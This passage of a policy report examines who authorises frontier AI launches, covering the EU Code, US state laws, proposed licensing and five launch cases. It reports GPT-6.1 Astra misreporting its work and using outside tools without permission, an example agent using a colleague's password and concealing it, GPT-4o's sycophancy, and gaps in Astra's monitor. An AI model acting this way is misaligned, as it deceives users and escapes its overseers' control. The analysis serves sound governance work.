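A favourable finding allows a launch but does not require one, while an unfavourable finding forbids it. The Code does not let an executive overrule the reviewers and launch anyway, even for a good reason such as helping forty hospitals under attack. To launch legitimately, the company would first have to determine that the risk was acceptable for those hospitals. It might well be, and the reasoning would then be on record.

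The weakness is that pressure to launch moves to the people who make the finding. The two measures don't prohibit one executive from making both the finding and the decision.

The Code's duty to allocate responsibility only partly addresses this. A company must decide who oversees its management of severe risks, who owns the risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the whole process is adequate. The Code recommends that a committee of directors or another independent body have oversight. Executives who run research and products would own the risks their work creates, a different executive who doesn't run those activities would monitor them, and an internal auditor or someone similar would provide the assurance. This keeps the sponsor of a launch from monitoring her own work, although she might still make the finding on risk.

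OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. Its board oversees these risks for EU purposes and receives material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI doesn't explain in the framework whether the Irish directors could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved. They have a strong reason to want that power, since their company is responsible for complying with the Code.

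The EU doesn't approve models before launch. A developer that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. The Commission can therefore block a model, but would usually do so only after people had started using it.

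### State laws and the White House accord

American rules rely more on disclosure. The table shows the main ones as they stood in early December 2026, with one proposal for comparison.

| Measure | Status | Main duties for large developers | Permission needed to launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
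| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | No |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |

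California's SB 53 affects launch decisions more than a simple disclosure rule would, because the state can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use one extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

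Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has taken advantage of this. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with the law, omits several promises in its Preparedness Framework, including the promise to stop further development of a Critical model. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. Even so, OpenAI has put its stricter promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

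New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require a check by someone outside the company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House accord could bring in outside auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that launched despite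 an auditor's warning would at most be breaking a promise.

A court can also intervene. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face incident. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law by testing without adequate safeguards, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from those practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

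If Bonta wins, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI develops its models. That would be slower and less predictable than a licensing system, because the judge would have to learn the subject from each side's lawyers, and the ruling would come long after the event.

### Making the government the authoriser

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only Schiff's would require approval in advance.

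The difference between a power to block a launch and a requirement for approval matters when the evidence is unclear. A regulator that can block a model has to notice the problem and act in time, or the launch goes ahead. If the developer needs approval, the launch cannot go ahead until the developer persuades someone that the model is safe enough, as Thiokol once had to persuade NASA that its boosters were ready to fly.

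Government approval wouldn't replace the company's decision. OpenAI could still hold back a model the regulator had cleared, as it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company would lose only the power to accept a large risk on the public's behalf without government approval.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and he would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

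Amodei's plan would cover dangers that a release approval would miss. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a rule that covered only releases would have come too late. The waiting period is also simple. Officials wouldn't need to understand a model to check whether 60 days had passed, although someone would have to decide whether the model was much stronger.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. The worry is reasonable, since a company with thirty employees can't afford the large compliance department that Anthropic can, but it bears more on who should have to comply than on whether anyone should. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments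 while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and a law could exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

Finding people who can judge the evidence is a more practical difficulty. Even with full access to the model and its training, OpenAI's testers took more than three weeks to establish what Astra could do. Officials would need comparable access and skills, but AI companies can pay people with those skills far more than governments can. Without both, the regulator would depend on the developer's summary, and its approval would mean little. Officials who fear blame for a disaster might also refuse too many models, because hardly anyone would notice the people a useful model could have helped.

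The government has its own interests too. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, so officials might approve a doubtful model because another department wanted to use it. To guard against this, a licensing law could require a separate readiness report, as the US Department of Energy does, with technical staff publishing a finding before a political appointee makes the decision.

Government approval might also make companies less careful. A chief executive who knows that a regulator will check the model may be tempted to rely on the regulator to find its problems, and after an accident she could cite the licence in her defence. A law could reduce this risk by keeping the company liable for harm even after approval. It would need to state that liability explicitly, since an approved company will probably argue that it did everything the law required.

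None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses of that Congress, but a licensing law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

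## Launches refused, restricted, rushed and withdrawn

Companies still make nearly all launch decisions themselves, so the best way to judge their launch procedures is by what they did when a launch was in doubt. Five such cases are public in some detail. Four involve OpenAI's models and one involves Anthropic's. The earliest dates from 2022, before either company had published a safety framework.

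### Bing in India, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, before the public had heard of GPT-4, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said he had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval, according to Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) in the New York Times. He said the board learnt of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

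Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach by accident. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Altman hadn't mentioned it in the meeting.

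Nobody showed the joint board any evidence before the model reached the public, so the board did not misjudge it, but its later approval was worth little as a check. Calling the exercise a test may have made the board easier to skip. Engineers routinely try a change on a small share of users before deciding whether to launch it, but for those users the change has already launched. A rule about who must approve a launch therefore has to set the number of outside users at which a test counts as a launch, and one is the safest threshold.

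### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users. A week later, in its review *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update also agreed with users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

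Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

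The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then checked it partly by whether users liked it. People often enjoy flattery, so a model that had learnt to flatter would do well in both. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence about the model's manner that didn't depend on pleasing users.

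OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The review doesn't identify who weighed the testers' doubts against the scores. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, would not have helped much, because it covers dangerous capabilities, and a chatbot doesn't gain those by becoming more flattering.

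OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) as further grounds for blocking a launch. It would block a launch based on testers' judgement even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, which in effect added a second readiness finding to the one on dangerous capabilities.

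### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI had a severe finding about Astra and had already written down how to respond. Its 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework lists security practices and example safeguards for the High level, but not for the Critical level.

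| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level; paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold, while some training and testing continued |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Found that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
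| 3 September | Released the model |

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. In its three posts between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not mention the halt rule. It said that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, which the framework also requires. It also said it had delayed parts of the work while it built and tested those safeguards. On 7 August, it had presented the stricter controls as the way to let development continue safely.

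That explanation is defensible. The rule no longer applies once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and in August it specified many, including stronger sandboxes, encryption of Astra's saved copies and monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI also hadn't yet established that Astra was Critical.

But OpenAI appears not to have published a Critical standard, so outsiders can't compare those safeguards with it. The company also announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in the same post that declared its safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly had a Critical model without adequate protection. It had restarted the large training run four days before that post. A rule that lifts when the company has written a specification gives little protection if the company alone decides whether the specification is good enough. The rule would be stronger if someone outside the research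 team had to approve the specification and OpenAI had to publish at least a summary before work resumed.

OpenAI judged the capability itself strictly. In one of its tests, Astra worked alone for 29 hours and broke into a browser, but experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI told the model to try the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those failures to rate the model only High, but it didn't.

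OpenAI and Anthropic also faced pressure not to slow down. Days before OpenAI described its training pauses on 18 August, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The evidence on safeguards was good but incomplete. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) that made Astra help develop attacks, and the company took measures against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI warned that the system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The system doesn't cover one of the interfaces that connect customers' software to Astra. For some requests through another, it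 can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI knew of these gaps when it launched, so they were part of the residual risk it accepted.

The same system card is unusually informative about who decided. A confidential Safeguards Report, fuller than the public summary, informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient". Under the framework, the group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and leadership decides whether to launch, but according to the card's wording, leadership did both. This would make no practical difference if everyone agreed, as they may well have, but the card doesn't give the date of the group's recommendation, name the leader or mention whether anyone dissented.

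### GPT-6.1 Astra, refused

OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release within days or weeks. The announcement came 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra and the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had often presented new products. According to the Greek news site reporter.gr, the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

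The model had become worse in two ways, according to extracts from the Journal's report in thezvi. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and this gain may have been connected to its tendency to exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult, CBS News reported. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room and the booking system locks it out. A lazy agent gives up, while an overeager one finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and books the room. Training that rewards only completed bookings will favour the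 second agent. If that agent then reports "Room booked" without mentioning the password, the user has no reason to check. Exceeding authority and leaving it out of the report are therefore more dangerous together than either would be alone.

As with GPT-4o, a new version had improved in ways that customers would notice but behaved worse. This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour, so those who wanted to stop the launch could point to scores as well as their own unease. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The decision doesn't show that the promise worked, because after a summer in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid releasing an agent that exceeded its authority even without the promise.

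Nobody appears to have said publicly who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but the published statements attribute the decision to the company. According to thezvi, Altman described it on CNBC as the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, the product's managers may not have wanted to launch it, and the reviewers may not have had to overrule anyone.

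According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report didn't name them. OpenAI normally publishes test results in a system card when it launches a model, so the public can learn less about a refused launch than an approved one.

OpenAI also didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe wherever they run but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use is lower. If employees kept using the model for practical work, a model known to exceed its authority may have had access to the company's code and internal systems.

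The refusal applied to one trained version. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and later GPT-6 models. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, noted that OpenAI gave no new release date at the time. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its standards, which sounds more like a delay than a final refusal.

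### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one model with two sets of conditions

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

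This kind of release requires two readiness findings. Reviewers have to decide whether Fable's safeguards are strong enough for the general public, including people who will try to get round them, and whether the vetting of Mythos customers makes up for the safeguards Mythos lacks. A company could certify Fable but not Mythos because nobody had checked how easily an impostor could pass the vetting. Whoever authorises the launch can also decide differently for each product.

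Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it would not release a powerful model called Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs. At first, only organisations that Anthropic had approved could use it. Several months later, Anthropic released a version to everyone, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, which carried the BBC's reporting. By September, OpenAI and Google were also keeping their models' strongest hacking abilities for selected customers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

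OpenAI's figures for Astra illustrate how much access conditions can change what a model will do for a user. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Defenders need these demonstrations to find out which flaws are urgent, but an attacker could use them immediately. In a test of more advanced hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even for Daybreak Blue users.

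A condition on access is only as effective as the company's ability to enforce it. Anyone who steals a vetted researcher's account gets the researcher's version of the model. OpenAI included stolen accounts among the threats it assessed, and individuals who don't turn on extra account security get only standard access to Astra. A vetted customer may also use the model for unapproved work, so someone has to keep checking after the application succeeds.

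A company can also restrict a launch for a short time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days". A first stage that short can reveal crashes or leaked passwords, but probably not misbehaviour that occurs once in a month of work. Announcing the next stage in advance also made it harder for OpenAI to stop after the first.

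Conditions can also make it too easy to agree. Suppose reviewers want to refuse a model and the sponsor wants to launch it to everyone, so they settle on 50 approved customers. Nobody has shown that the model is safe for those 50. The sponsor then asks for 500, and later for 5,000, and each step looks too small to refuse. To prevent this, the reviewers should state at the start what evidence would justify each larger group and what would make them shrink it again.

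### Withdrawing a model

A company can take back a launch in several ways, some much faster than others.

| What the company does | How long it takes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a research model's output | Within 35 seconds of an order at OpenAI | Covers research, not products |
| Pauses or ends one conversation automatically | Soon after a monitor detects a problem | The harm may already have happened |
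| Changes the model's standing instructions | Hours, as with GPT-4o | The faulty model is still in use |
| Restores the previous version | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Customers' work may depend on the new one |
| Recalls weights that people have downloaded | Impossible | None of the other methods will work either |

When Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's open model in July 2025, one reason he gave was that once the weights are out "they can’t be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Publishing weights therefore needs stronger evidence than launching a model on the company's own servers.

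The 35-second control works because OpenAI built it into the systems that run its models. A stop order doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch, IT之家 reports. Products need something similar, but they are harder to stop cleanly. If a company switches off an agent that is halfway through moving a hospital's records, the records may be split between two systems.

OpenAI watched its GPT-4o update for two days before acting to withdraw it, which was longer than the withdrawal itself took. That delay was tolerable for flattery, although some vulnerable users may have been harmed, but it would be far too long for a model that was helping people break into power stations. A company could shorten the delay by deciding before launch what would trigger a withdrawal. For example, two confirmed cases of an agent using a password without permission could be enough for the engineer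 on duty to restore the old version. The company would need to keep that version running, which takes computing power. Reviewers would also need to confirm that it was still safe to use, because attackers may have learnt to exploit a flaw in it since it was replaced.

OpenAI's rules are less definite about withdrawing a model than about launching one. Its leadership can order a withdrawal, and the board can reverse a launch decision. But if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working, the 2025 framework commits OpenAI only to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for the review, so customers could keep using the model without new restrictions for weeks.

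Companies can retire internal models too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. This was easier than withdrawing a product because no customers depended on the model.

Earlier in 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic revoke access to Claude Mythos and Fable 5. US officials therefore already had some power to reverse a launch, though no federal law required their approval beforehand.

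### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Evidence at the time | Who certified | Who authorised | Outcome | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India | Unknown | Nobody beforehand; the joint board approved later | Someone at Microsoft | The test went ahead | Who approved it, and why they skipped the board |
| GPT-4o update | Good scores; some testers uneasy | Unnamed staff | Unnamed | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Who decided that the scores outweighed the doubts |
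| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability; stronger safeguards with known gaps | Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Leadership | Released with limits on access | The group's full recommendation and any dissent |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More capable, but less honest and more likely to exceed its authority | Unknown | Unknown | Refused | The two evaluations, the scores and any further internal use |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | One model with two sets of safeguards | Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve | Under the same policy, the officer again | Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved organisations | A full Risk Report, which isn't due until February 2027 |

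In these cases, OpenAI's launch decisions became more cautious between 2022 and 2026. In India in 2022, nobody consulted the reviewers. In 2025, OpenAI heard its testers' doubts and launched anyway, and in 2026 it refused to launch a model over similar doubts about the model's conduct. It is unclear how much of this change came from better procedures, because OpenAI's models had also become more dangerous, and prosecutors, investors and the press were watching the company more closely.

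OpenAI also lost fairly little by refusing to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Its predecessor was less than a month old and still OpenAI's strongest released model, and OpenAI could reuse the base model. The new version's faults would have annoyed customers as well as worried safety staff. A harder test would be a model that customers loved, that a rival was about to match and that reviewers distrusted for reasons they couldn't prove. OpenAI faced a mild version of that test with the GPT-4o update and failed it. Astra was closer to the harder test in importance, but the public record doesn't show whether any reviewer wanted to wait.

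These five decisions are also not a fair sample. A company has much more reason to announce a refusal that makes it look careful than to announce that an executive overruled the reviewers. The public learnt about the test in India from a former employee, and about two delays requested by OpenAI's board committee from testimony in a lawsuit. Companies may have refused many other launches, and gone ahead with others despite objections, without anyone outside knowing.

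Even a complete list of refusals wouldn't show how good the reviewers are. Suppose a company launches 19 models and refuses to launch one. The reviewers made no mistakes if only the refused model was unsafe, but they missed four if it was one of five unsafe models. Some of those four may not have caused visible harm yet. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know what the reviewers recommended for all 20 models and what happened after each launch.

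Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told the BBC that the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra was a welcome sign and that independent, government-approved regulators should also monitor and verify safety. An outside body could at least have confirmed which tests the model failed and by how much. It could also review approvals, where outside checks matter more because a company that refuses a model has usually told the public that something was wrong with it.
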